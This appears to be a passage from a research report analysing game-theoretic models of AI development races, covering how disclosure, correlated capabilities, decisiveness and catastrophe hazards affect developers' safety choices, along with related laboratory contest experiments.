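Here m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. The size of the lead matters, rather than the ratio as in the softer contests of the first section. At m = 6, a developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins 95 per cent of the time.

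Emery-Xu and colleagues solve the model under the same three information conditions. When developers know neither their own capability nor their rivals', safety is the smaller of 1 and μ/(2eD), where D is the most capable type's probability of winning minus the least capable type's. Luck reduces D, so developers gain less by cutting corners. In the paper's main example, where μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, risk is zero until m reaches about 4.8, then rises towards 20 per cent.

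When developers know only their own capabilities, risk is at least as high as when they know no one's, and it again rises with decisiveness. In the main example, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

Two evenly matched developers show why. If both choose safety s, each wins half the time. Giving up a little safety costs a developer 1/2 per unit, because its own safety matters only if it wins. It also raises the chance of winning by m/4 per unit, and winning instead of losing is worth e·s. The two balance at

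s = 2/(m·e),

or at 1 if that is smaller. (This formula is this report's own, derived from their assumptions.) With e = 0.9, safety is zero in the fully decisive race, 0.22 at m = 10, 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.74 at m = 3. Some luck therefore does a great deal for the very pairs that make public information dangerous. It does less when capabilities are private, because a developer that doesn't know it has a close rival was never cutting safety to zero in the first place.

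The two papers therefore disagree less than their summaries suggest. In both, either private or public information can be riskier. Armstrong and colleagues find that this depends on enmity and the range of capabilities, but they assume that the higher score always wins, which is the assumption most favourable to secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. Their example is also close to a tie, since Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5 per cent under both private and public information at those values. Under the same formulas, when μ is at least 1 + e, public information is riskier if μ exceeds ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e). Emery-Xu and colleagues print this threshold with a cube where the square should be.

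Whether publishing capabilities makes a race safer thus depends on m, which is hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is low early in a technology's development and rises as the path becomes clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret.

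They also match four cases to their predictions. The launch of Sputnik revealed a close rival and set off the space race, while South Africa's hidden nuclear programme provoked no race. Soviet bluffing about missiles led the United States to believe it was behind, and it built far more missiles than it needed. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that know they are far behind mostly don't compete. They already had the model when they picked one case for each prediction, so the cases illustrate the predictions but don't test them. The missile and space races were also largely about speed and spending, which the model doesn't include.

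Both papers assume that only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by giving the winner's safety a weight of γ and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ, which fits cases where each side runs risky tests during the race. A developer then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. With equal weights and no information about capabilities, safety in the fully decisive version of their example falls from 0.80 to 0.44. Counting both developers' safety may be more realistic for AI, where a developer in second place usually releases its system anyway.

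### If capabilities are correlated

Both papers assume that developers' capabilities are statistically independent, which is unlikely when developers hire from each other, buy the same chips and read the same research. The calculations that follow are this report's own extension of the two models.

Suppose each developer's capability is the sum of a common component and a component of its own. The common component raises or lowers both scores equally, so it drops out of the gap. If capabilities are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and correlation r (no longer the exponent from the first section), the gap has standard deviation σ√(2(1 − r)), and its average size is

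2σ√((1 − r)/π).

The mean gap is proportional to the square root of 1 − r, so a correlation of r = 0.75 halves it compared with no correlation. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety is gap/e for any gap below e, so safety falls almost in proportion to the mean gap.

The table uses e = 0.9 and σ = 0.416, the spread of capabilities in Emery-Xu and colleagues' example. The first three risk columns assume that the higher score always wins.

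| Correlation r | Mean gap | Risk, no capabilities known | Risk, own capability known | Risk, both known | Risk, both known, m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 18% | 50% | 51% | 45% |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 42% | 56% | 64% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 59% | 65% | 74% | 57% |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 74% | 76% | 84% | 60% |

Correlation raises the risk in every column. With public information and r = 0.75, average safety falls by slightly less than half, from 0.49 to 0.26, because some of the widest gaps were larger than full safety required. Developers that know nothing lose most of their advantage because each can still infer that the race will be close, which is reason enough to reduce safety even though it can't tell who is ahead.

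Luck reduces the effect considerably. At m = 6, even two developers with identical capabilities keep a safety of 0.37, so the risk can't exceed 63 per cent however strong the correlation. In the fully decisive race, the risk approaches 100 per cent.

When capabilities are private but correlated, a developer can use its own capability to estimate its rival's. If capabilities are independent, a developer one standard deviation above average believes it has an 84 per cent chance of being ahead. At a correlation of r = 0.75, that falls to 65 per cent, and the developer cuts its safety from 0.57 to 0.40. A developer one standard deviation below average sees its chance of being ahead rise from 16 to 35 per cent, but its safety barely changes, from 0.24 to 0.25. Nearly all the added danger comes from strong developers becoming less sure that they are ahead.

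When capabilities are affiliated, as they are in the normal case with positive correlation, the more capable developer always has the higher score, as in an ordinary auction. Strong correlation can reverse this order in all-pay contests, but not here, because a developer that expects to lose saves nothing by holding back. This argument does not hold if the loser's safety also counts.

Correlation can also make disclosure riskier. In the table, public and private information carry about the same risk when capabilities are independent, but at r = 0.75 the risk is 9 percentage points higher with public information. In the all-pay contests of the previous section, publishing positively correlated values lowered the effort of two developers. If the race is decisive enough, a regulator could therefore reduce both spending and safety by publishing what it knows.

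These results hold the total spread of capabilities fixed, so a larger common component leaves less room for differences. If a new shared method simply adds to what both developers can do, the correlation rises, but the gap and safety in the public case stay the same. Safety depends on how much the developers differ apart from what they share.

### What the recent models assume

Several models from 2025 and 2026 address whether competition makes AI races reckless. The developers' information ranges from full knowledge to a single shared view, and none of the set-ups described here includes correlated private signals.

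Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed and an AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part. Suppose the winner gains 1 if AGI is safe, every firm loses 3 if it is catastrophic, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent. The winner expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and a bystander expects −0.9, so a firm would rather win if another firm would otherwise build AGI.

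When each firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk of catastrophe falls on one side of the same critical number of firms and rises on the other. According to UChicago News, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, so restricting computing power can backfire. If a firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals slow down too. The paper's abstract traces risk to market structure, resources and institutions, but does not list private information among the sources.

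In *Competitively irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. The danger comes from having at least two, and additional ones make the race less reckless. Players choose the same level of activity even when they value winning differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can be an equilibrium. The abstract does not present these differences in value as private information. These two papers and the mixed result of Armstrong and colleagues for private capabilities do not support a general rule that fewer developers make a race safer.

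*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster one with less risk mitigation. Exactly one of them develops AGI. The model explicitly assumes that both have the same information and the same perception of the benefits and risks, so their beliefs are perfectly correlated and each knows it. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, both tend to accelerate. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham, Kavner and Moon argue that coordination has to rest on common knowledge of the dangers. Their model assumes that common knowledge from the start, so it can't show what happens while countries still disagree.

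*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), also studies two states that each either race or pause. Both know the capability gap. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts, and the same logistic formula as before decides the winner, with 1/σ in place of m. A catastrophe can be worse than losing the race, and C measures how bad it is in units of the value of a safe win. The table applies the paper's thresholds to a winner-takes-all race in which σ is 0.1, so m is 10.

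| Cost of catastrophe C | Equal capabilities | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Where the table gives two outcomes, each state prefers to do whatever the other does. This complicates the earlier result that a smaller gap is more dangerous. Equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches about 1.6, whereas with a gap of 0.2, C must reach about 3.6 to restrain the follower. But equal states are certain to pause only when C exceeds about 8.9. If correlation makes capabilities more equal, it therefore makes an agreement to pause easier to keep, but also makes a race more likely when there is no agreement.

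Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the gap to later work. Citing Armstrong and colleagues, they conjecture that this uncertainty would make a pause easier to sustain. Given what Emery-Xu and colleagues found, that may be true only when the race is decisive.

The size of the catastrophe matters in this model because a state can make catastrophe less likely by pausing. In preemption models, where developers choose when to deploy, the size may not matter. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines timing, so even an enormous loss deters nobody. A shared loss therefore restrains a developer only if its own restraint changes the odds of catastrophe. The next section covers timing, including Fudenberg and Koh's model of developers that learn as they go.

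If private beliefs about danger are added to the model of Roussel and colleagues, correlation between those beliefs can slow the race. The following example is again this report's own. Suppose two equally capable developers each see evidence that is either alarming or reassuring. An alarmed developer puts C at 2 and a reassured one puts it at 1, and neither would change its estimate if it saw the other's evidence. A reassured developer always races. An alarmed one gains 0.05 by pausing if its rival also pauses, but loses 0.19 if its rival races, so it pauses only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that the rival will pause.

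If the developers' evidence is independent and each kind is equally likely, an alarmed developer has only a 50 per cent chance of facing an alarmed rival, and both developers race whatever they have seen. With the correlated signals from the first section's table, the chance rises to 82 per cent, and there is an equilibrium in which alarmed developers pause. Correlation makes an alarmed developer more confident that its rival is alarmed too, without making the developers more worried on average. Both could still race, because an alarmed developer that expects its rival to race will also race.

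## Races in which developers learn as they go

In a one-shot contest, a developer chooses its total effort before seeing what its rivals do. But research programmes run for years, and developers watch one another. When a rival carries on, speeds up or quits, a developer can infer something about what the rival knows and change its own plans. Correlated beliefs therefore matter at the start, when a developer uses its own signal to estimate its rival's, and again each time the rival makes a visible move.

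### Paying until one side quits

The simplest race of this kind is the war of attrition. Two developers each spend one unit of effort per unit of time until one quits and the other wins the prize. The winner stops spending when the loser quits, so both spend the same amount. In the all-pay contest, by contrast, the winner may spend far more than it needed to.

Suppose both developers value the prize at V and know this. Each spends one unit of effort per unit of time while it stays in the race, and wins V if its rival quits first. A developer is indifferent between staying and quitting only if its rival quits at a rate of 1/V per unit of time. When both quit at that rate, the race lasts V/2 on average, and their combined effort averages V. Expected rents are therefore zero, and total effort is the same as in the all-pay contest.

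In the earlier example, each developer has a private value of 15 or 30, and the two developers' values match with probability s. A developer with a value of 15 stays only while it expects its rival to quit at a rate of at least 1/15. For a developer with a value of 30, the minimum rate is 1/30. Chi and colleagues prove that there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium and that it can take three forms. In this example, if s is at most 0.586, developers with a value of 15 always quit first. If s is between 0.586 and 2/3, developers with a value of 30 stay at first but begin to quit before all those with a value of 15 have left. If s is above 2/3, both types may quit from the start.

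In this middle case, a developer with the lower value sometimes wins, and one with the higher value still earns a rent. This combination never occurs in the all-pay contest with two positively correlated values. The difference comes from what a developer learns while it waits. At s = 0.6, low types initially quit just often enough to keep another low type in the race, which earns a high type 1.33 units for each unit of effort. The longer the rival stays, the more likely it is to have a value of 30 too, and a developer with a value of 30 reaches that conclusion sooner than a low type does. Once five-sixths of the low types have quit, the high type's gain from waiting has dropped to the break-even point. It can then quit at any moment without giving up its expected gain from the early stage. In the all-pay contest, each extra unit of effort within the low type's range earns a high type the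 same amount, so either the whole range is worth crossing or none of it is.

The table applies Chi and colleagues' equations to these values.

| Chance s that values match | High type's rent, all-pay | High type's rent, attrition | Chance that 15 outlasts 30 in the war of attrition | Total effort, all-pay | Total effort, attrition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 | 0 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
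| 0.60 | 3.00 | 1.53 | under 0.1% | 22.50 | 23.96 |
| 0.67 (2/3) | 0 | 0 | 6% | 25.00 | 24.69 |
| 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 24% | 23.42 | 23.20 |

With moderate correlation, the war of attrition produces more effort than the all-pay contest because it leaves developers a smaller rent. Once rents have disappeared from both, the war of attrition produces slightly less effort, because the developer with the lower value wins more often and the prize is worth less to that developer. The order switches at s of about 0.66. Chi and colleagues prove that both effects are general, and that the war of attrition always produces more effort with a common value, where the prize is worth the same whoever wins. In the earlier common-value example, rents were so small that the difference would be slight.

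These results cover only two developers, because the standard war of attrition has no symmetric equilibrium with more. The model also represents research poorly in one respect. Nobody makes progress in a war of attrition, so a rival that stays is only an obstacle, whereas a rival that stays in a research race may know that the technology works.

### When nobody knows whether the technology will work

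*Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms racing to make the same invention. Each firm pays a constant cost while it remains in the race and cannot return once it quits. Either may succeed at any moment, at a rate that depends on its own efficiency, which both firms know, and on the promise of the technology, which neither knows. Each firm receives a private signal of that promise before it starts. Afterwards it sees only whether anyone has succeeded and whether its rival is still in the race.

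The firms' signals are correlated because they depend on the same unknown. Both firms become more pessimistic as time passes without a success, and a firm quits when the expected rate of success times the prize no longer covers its costs.

In the equilibria Moscarini and Squintani study, a firm with a better signal plans to stay in the race longer. A rival that is still in the race must therefore have a signal above some level, which rises with time. When the rival quits, the remaining firm learns that the rival's signal was exactly at that level, the worst it could have been, and immediately lowers its own estimate.

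When its rival quits, a firm that was already close to quitting leaves immediately and wishes it had left earlier, which Moscarini and Squintani call the survivor's curse. The firm had planned to quit when it would only just break even, assuming its rival's signal was above the level at which the rival would quit. If the signal turns out to be at that level, the firm has been losing money in expectation for some time.

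Their worked example can be used to calculate the delay. Suppose each developer's private signal is the time a small pilot project took to produce its first success, so a shorter time is better news. Before the pilots, the success rate has an exponential distribution with a mean of one a year. Each developer needs an expected rate of at least one a year to cover its costs. Developer A's pilot took six months.

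| B's pilot | A quits at | B quits at | Both would quit at, if they shared results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7.7 months | 7.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 5 months | 7.7 months | 7.7 months | 6.5 months |
| 1 month | 7.7 months | 9.3 months | 8.5 months |

In the middle row, B had planned to continue until month 8.4. When A quits at 7.7, B infers how long A's pilot took and quits at once, more than a month after both should have stopped. In the bottom row, A quits too early because it underestimates what B has found. Moscarini and Squintani call this mistake the quitter's curse.

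A firm with a middling signal joins the race only if it sees its rival join, because the rival's willingness to invest is evidence that the technology is promising. Two unsure developers can therefore both enter the race, each partly because the other appears confident.

Moscarini and Squintani propose a test for private information of this kind. Firms with different costs would leave the race at different times if signals were public, but they may leave together if signals are private, because one firm's exit triggers the other's. They mention the "fifth generation" computers of the 1980s as an example, which teams in Japan, the United States and Europe all abandoned around the start of the 1990s. The example is only suggestive, because public bad news could also have led every team to quit at about the same time.

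Secrecy lengthens the two firms' combined research time when one firm's exit triggers the other's. In other cases the combined time is the same as it would be with public signals, or shorter if the less efficient firm is the more optimistic. An earlier version of the paper, *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (2007), finds that pessimistic firms leave so early that there is too little research overall, at least from the viewpoint of a sufficiently impatient planner.

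### When one developer is better informed

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, keep this structure but simplify what the firms are uncertain about. The innovation is either feasible or impossible, and if it is feasible, each active firm succeeds at a constant rate. An incumbent and a startup each receive an optimistic or pessimistic signal, and the incumbent's is more often right. The two firms have the same costs and ability, and would win the same prize.

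A firm should continue while its probability that the innovation is feasible is above a break-even level p\*, at which the expected success rate times the prize equals the cost. Each firm's lack of success is evidence against feasibility, so the odds of feasibility fall faster when two firms are active. After time t without a success, the odds are multiplied by e^(−λt) if one firm is active and by e^(−2λt) if two are, where λ is each firm's success rate if the innovation is feasible.

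For example, suppose the chance of feasibility is 50 per cent, λ is one success a year and p\* is 10 per cent. The incumbent's signal is right 80 per cent of the time and the startup's 60 per cent. Awaya and Krishna's formulas give the following quitting times, in months, if nobody succeeds.

| Incumbent's signal | Startup's signal | Incumbent quits | Startup quits | Both would quit, if signals were public |
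|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | 4.9 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Pessimistic | Optimistic | 4.9 | 9.7 | 7.3 |
| Optimistic | Pessimistic | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Optimistic | Optimistic | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |

A pessimistic incumbent trusts its own signal and leaves in month 5. It could learn the startup's signal by waiting, but a pessimistic startup would not quit until month 19, and waiting that long would cost the incumbent far more than such a weak signal is worth. The startup learns the incumbent's signal cheaply, by seeing whether the incumbent is still there after month 5. If the incumbent has gone, a pessimistic startup follows immediately and an optimistic one continues alone for almost five more months. Except when a pessimistic incumbent faces an optimistic startup, the two firms leave together and are equally likely to win.

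The startup therefore wins more often and earns more, even though it knows less. Awaya and Krishna prove that such an equilibrium always exists, though the two firms do equally well if a pessimistic incumbent and an optimistic startup would not find the research worthwhile even after pooling their signals. They also prove that the equilibrium outcome is unique when the gap in information is large enough, as it is here. The advantage in this example is small, with the startup winning 23.1 per cent of all races and the incumbent 22.2 per cent.

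Each firm's payoff still rises with the accuracy of its own signal, and Awaya and Krishna show that an incumbent would lose by replacing its experienced researchers with novices. The incumbent's disadvantage is that it has less reason to learn from its rival. If firms cannot see each other quit, neither can learn from the other, and the better-informed firm then earns more.

In the table, private signals change combined research time only when both firms are pessimistic, which happens in 28 per cent of races. Both firms then continue for twice as long as they would if the signals were public. When only the incumbent is pessimistic, it exits earlier and the startup exits later, so the total is the same as with public signals. In the all-pay contest for a common prize, a gap in information reduced total effort, but here private signals increase research time because neither firm can see early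 enough that the other is also pessimistic.

Awaya and Krishna report that firms in their model invest more than a planner would want, the opposite of the result in Moscarini and Squintani's earlier version. Findings on the effect of sharing information also differ. In the models above, firms receive their private information before the race. In *Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption*, Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2021) instead study researchers who can share or hide experimental results during the race. They find that competition reduces experimentation and that sharing can increase it when feasibility is uncertain. Openness about feasibility can therefore lengthen or shorten a race, depending on when developers get their information.

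### Racing, pacing and hidden progress

In all these models a developer either continues at full cost or leaves for good, but it might prefer to slow down, particularly if it fears what the technology could do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. They take the question from AI executives' calls in September 2026 to pace development.

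Each firm chooses a speed between zero and one at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, the level of capability society can handle, advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than one. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds that level, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is greater than β. Development costs nothing, so racing intensity in this model refers to speed rather than spending.

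Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race a little further before pausing until its rival or safety catches up. When the firms are level, they pause if they are ahead of safety and then advance together at speed g. If capability is so far ahead of safety that waiting would not be worthwhile, they race even under the pacing profile.

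The outcome depends on the hazard, which is the yearly risk of disaster from racing. If that risk grows as capability pulls ahead, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into a single equivalent figure. Suppose α is 20 per cent a year, β is 10 per cent and g is half of full speed. A firm that slows to g while its rival keeps racing gives up 10 percentage points of annual profit growth, which is (1 − g)α. If both slow down, each gets half of that back because its rival has slowed too, so each gives up only 5 points, or (1 − g)(α − β). These two amounts divide the possible hazards into three regions.

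When the hazard is below 5 per cent a year, both firms are better off racing, and neither can be held to a slower pace. Above 10 per cent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium, while pacing is. Between 5 and 10 per cent, pacing and racing everywhere are both equilibria. With a hazard of 9 per cent and a discount rate of 30 per cent, pacing from the safety level is worth 4.0 years of current profits to each firm, compared with 3.4 for racing. Neither firm can get the better outcome by slowing down alone, because a rival that expects a race will take the lead. The firms also have to start pacing early. If the hazard does not depend on how far capability is ahead of safety, two firms with equal capability will wait only if they are less than about seven and a half months of full-speed development ahead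 of safety.

Faster progress in safety favours pacing, because the firms then give up less growth by matching it. If g rose from half to three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 2.5 and 5 per cent. A higher hazard and greater patience also favour pacing.

So far each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new system becomes visible, and begins to affect profits and risk, only when the firm deploys it after a fixed lag. The firms can agree to pace, and to race forever if either is caught racing. But a firm that cheats can develop at full speed for the whole lag before its rival notices. With a lag of one year and g at one-half, it gains a lead equal to six months of full-speed development, which its rival can never close. The table uses the same values, again with a constant hazard.

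| Hazard from racing, per year | Equilibria if capability is visible | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | None |
| 5.5% | Racing or pacing | 5 months |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 11 months |
| 7% | Racing or pacing | 2 years |
| 9% | Racing or pacing | 6 years |
| 11% | Pacing | Any |

Visibility therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint. Racing also remains a possible outcome with a lag of any length, even in the bottom row. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Their model assumes that undeployed systems are harmless, so if these systems can cause harm, the case for such an evaluator is stronger than the model implies. Their related paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026),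 studies a race in which a firm that stops cannot restart, and focuses on how quickly firms can monitor each other and whether each believes the other is rational.

### If developers also disagree about the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have no private signals about the value of leading or the size of the danger. Both firms know the hazard, the profits and the speed of safety, and each can hide only its recent development from the other. The effect of private beliefs about danger is therefore an inference from their formulas, not one of their results.

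Two developers have again each seen either alarming or reassuring evidence, and neither would change its estimate on seeing the other's. An alarmed developer now puts the hazard at 9 per cent, and a reassured one puts it at 4 per cent. As before, a reassured developer always races, while an alarmed one wants to hold back only if its rival is alarmed too.

If capability is visible at once, the alarmed developer can start at the safe pace and speed up as soon as its rival does. Starting slowly risks nothing, so it hardly matters whether the two developers' beliefs are correlated. If capability becomes visible only after a lag, the developer has to choose a pace before it can see what its rival is doing. With a one-year lag, starting slowly gains it 0.40 years of current profits if the rival is alarmed and loses it 0.29 if the rival is secretly racing. It therefore starts slowly only if it is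 at least 42 per cent sure that its rival is alarmed. With a two-year lag, that threshold rises to 63 per cent.

Alarmed developers can pace with lags of up to about 16 months at the 50 per cent confidence that comes with independent evidence, and up to three and a half years at the 82 per cent that comes with the first section's correlated signals. Correlation can thus partly substitute for transparency, because a developer that cannot see its rival's progress can still guess from its own evidence what the rival is likely to do. Correlation also makes it more likely that two reassured developers will face each other, in which case they race.

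If the evidence concerned a shared hazard, each developer could also learn about the danger from its rival's speed. A developer whose own evidence was reassuring might slow down if its rival did, inferring that the rival had found something alarming. One with alarming evidence would become less worried if it saw its rival race. A developer might then slow its public releases to frighten its rival into slowing down, while continuing at full speed in private. It would gain more the longer its rival took to find out.

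## Laboratory tests

The predictions so far assume that competitors work out what their own information implies about their rivals and choose the best effort in response. Rentschler and Turocy (2017) tested whether people do this in *Tu mihi soli places*. They ran the two-player contest, using values of 15 and 30, with 200 people at Universidad Francisco Marroquín in Guatemala. Their draft is marked preliminary, and slides they presented in August 2015 report an earlier, smaller sample.

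### An experiment with correlated values

In every period, the computer drew a hidden number, 15 or 30 with equal odds. Each participant then saw a number of their own, which matched the hidden one with probability p. The prize was worth the participant's own number under private values, and the hidden number to both participants under common values. Participants chose an effort with a slider and paid that amount whether they won or lost. Amounts were in Guatemalan quetzales, so the larger prize was worth about four US dollars.

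Rentschler and Turocy set p at 0.6 or 0.9 for both kinds of value, and added a treatment with independent private values (p = 0.5). Two participants' numbers therefore matched 50 per cent of the time when p was 0.5, 52 per cent when it was 0.6 and 82 per cent when it was 0.9. Each pair stayed together for 40 periods and saw the full result after each one. Participants started with 120 quetzales, and ten periods chosen at random counted towards their pay.

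The slides cover 12 pairs per treatment and report averages for the last 20 periods, when participants had some experience. The 2017 draft covers 20 pairs per treatment, probably including the original 12, and reports results for the median pair over all 40 periods.

| Treatment | Predicted total effort | Average, last 20 periods (12 pairs) | Median pair, all periods (20 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
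| Private values, p = 0.5 | 18.75 | 25.96 | 26.54 |
| Private values, p = 0.6 | 19.50 | 28.11 | 26.73 |
| Private values, p = 0.9 | 23.43 | 31.74 | 32.31 |
| Common value, p = 0.6 | 21.90 | 28.76 | 26.76 |
| Common value, p = 0.9 | 22.50 | 30.74 | 30.39 |

With private values, effort rose with correlation. Total effort was 5.8 higher at p = 0.9 than at p = 0.5 in both samples, compared with a predicted difference of 4.7. But effort varied a lot between pairs. By a rough calculation from the spread in the 2015 sample, the 5.8 difference is about 2.3 standard errors, and the rise of 3.6 between p = 0.6 and p = 0.9 is only 1.2. The second comparison is less confounded, because participants in the p = 0.5 treatment had simpler instructions that didn't mention a hidden number.

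Earnings also moved in the predicted direction. In the last 20 periods of the 2015 sample, participants who drew the more valuable prize, worth 30, earned an average of 4.76 at p = 0.5, 0.94 at p = 0.6 and −3.45 at p = 0.9. The theoretical predictions are 7.5, 6.6 and zero. At p = 0.9, they would have done better to spend nothing.

To check whether low earnings only reflected poor play, Rentschler and Turocy calculated what each participant could have earned with the best possible effort against their partner's actual choices. Having a value of 30 instead of 15 raised these potential earnings by 8.5 at p = 0.5, 6.0 at p = 0.6 and 1.3 at p = 0.9. With 20 pairs per treatment, the drop from 6.0 to 1.3 is far too large to be chance. A high value is therefore mixed news when values are strongly correlated, even if nobody plays the equilibrium.

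That result doesn't show that participants noticed the correlation. If they had spent exactly what the theory predicts for independent values, the advantage of a high value would still have fallen, from 7.5 to 2.7, because participants with low values would usually have met low-value partners, whom they could have beaten by spending little.

The efforts of low-value participants are better evidence on whether people took the correlation into account. Anyone who ignored it would have had no reason to change their effort as p rose. In the 2017 draft, the median pair's average effort at a value of 15 increased with p, as the theory predicts, from 6.5 to 7.2 to 10.2. In the smaller 2015 sample, however, the difference between p = 0.6 and p = 0.9 was not statistically significant.

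These results do not show where racing intensity peaks. The theory predicts a peak at a 67 per cent chance of matching values, but the experiment had no treatment between 52 and 82 per cent, so its results are equally consistent with a peak in that range and a steady rise. Even adding a treatment at the predicted peak might not reveal it, since predicted effort falls only from 25.0 there to 23.4 at an 82 per cent chance of matching. With pairs as varied as those in the 2015 sample, an experiment would need more than 200 pairs per treatment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall that small.

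### What went wrong with a common value

When the prize had a common value, theory predicted that participants with high signals would always beat those with low signals at p = 0.6, but only 79 per cent of the time at p = 0.9. In the larger sample, they won 71 per cent of these contests at p = 0.6 and 79 per cent at p = 0.9, so their win rate rose with p instead of falling.

Individual participants showed the same pattern. Rentschler and Turocy compared each effort a participant made after a high signal with each effort the same participant made after a low one. The high-signal effort was larger in 69 per cent of these comparisons at p = 0.6 and 77 per cent at p = 0.9.

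Overspending by participants with low signals accounts for most of the discrepancy. At p = 0.6, they spent 11.1 on average in the median pair, more than twice the predicted 5.1, while those with high signals spent 16.5, almost exactly as predicted. The two signals imply similar expected prizes, 21 and 24, and participants with high signals spent about 1.5 times as much as those with low signals, rather than the predicted three times.

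Participants with low signals had little reason to stay within the predicted range of spending. If everyone else followed the equilibrium, spending 5 more than the top of that range would lose them only about 0.9 on average. So the earlier warning that a large gap in spending is poor evidence of a large gap in beliefs may apply less to real people than to the players in the model.

Rentschler and Turocy blame the difficulty of the reasoning. Participants with private values need to judge only how likely each kind of rival is, but with a common value they must also work out what the prize would be worth in each case, and people are generally bad at such calculations. Practice did not help much at p = 0.6, where efforts barely fell between the first and second halves. Even in the last 20 periods of the 2015 sample, about a fifth of efforts exceeded the expected value of the prize given the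 participant's signal, which guarantees a loss on average.

The totals tell us less about the theory here, because it predicts almost no difference between the two common-value treatments.

### Overspending

Participants spent more than predicted in every treatment. In the 2015 sample, they spent 35 to 44 per cent more than predicted when values were private. At p = 0.9, a pair's combined effort averaged more than 30, the most the prize could be worth to either participant. Participants finished with about 101 quetzales on average, although they could have kept all 120 they started with by never competing.

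Such losses are common in all-pay experiments. Rentschler and Turocy describe an experiment by Noussair and Silver in which six contestants had independent private values and many participants went bankrupt. Müller and Schotter found that average efforts exceeded the prediction with four contestants who had private information about costs. Exceptions include two-player contests studied by Potters and colleagues and by Ernst and Thöni.

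*Endogenous entry in contests with incomplete information* (Aycinena and Rentschler, 2016) describes the usual pattern behind the average as many efforts close to zero alongside many very aggressive ones. Spending nothing can be a sensible response to an aggressive rival. In Rentschler and Turocy's experiment, the best effort for a participant with a low value or signal was usually at or just above zero, given what their partner actually did.

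One proposed explanation is regret. A loser who learns the winning effort can see that spending a little more would have won, and participants may spend more to avoid that regret. Hyndman, Ozbay and Sujarittanonta (2012), in *Rent Seeking with Regretful Agents*, varied what participants learned after each contest. Efforts were always too high, but the excess was greater when participants learned the winning effort. Rentschler and Turocy's participants always saw it, so regret may have added to their spending. *Impulsive Behavior in Competition* considers whether people instead compete on impulse.

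People may also enjoy winning for its own sake. Suppose a win is worth an extra 7.5 quetzales to everyone. The table shows the solutions to the same equations with that amount added to both prizes, a calculation that Rentschler and Turocy do not make. Each cell gives average effort for a low value or signal, then for a high one. The last column shows the median pair in the 2017 draft.

| Treatment | Standard prediction | With 7.5 added for winning | Observed |
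|---|---|---|---|
| Private values, p = 0.5 | 3.8 and 15.0 | 5.6 and 20.6 | 6.5 and 19.2 |
| Private values, p = 0.6 | 3.9 and 15.6 | 5.9 and 21.5 | 7.2 and 19.5 |
| Private values, p = 0.9 | 6.6 and 16.9 | 10.1 and 20.6 | 10.2 and 20.5 |
| Common value, p = 0.6 | 5.1 and 16.8 | 7.1 and 22.7 | 11.1 and 16.5 |
| Common value, p = 0.9 | 7.1 and 15.4 | 10.7 and 19.3 | 10.1 and 19.2 |

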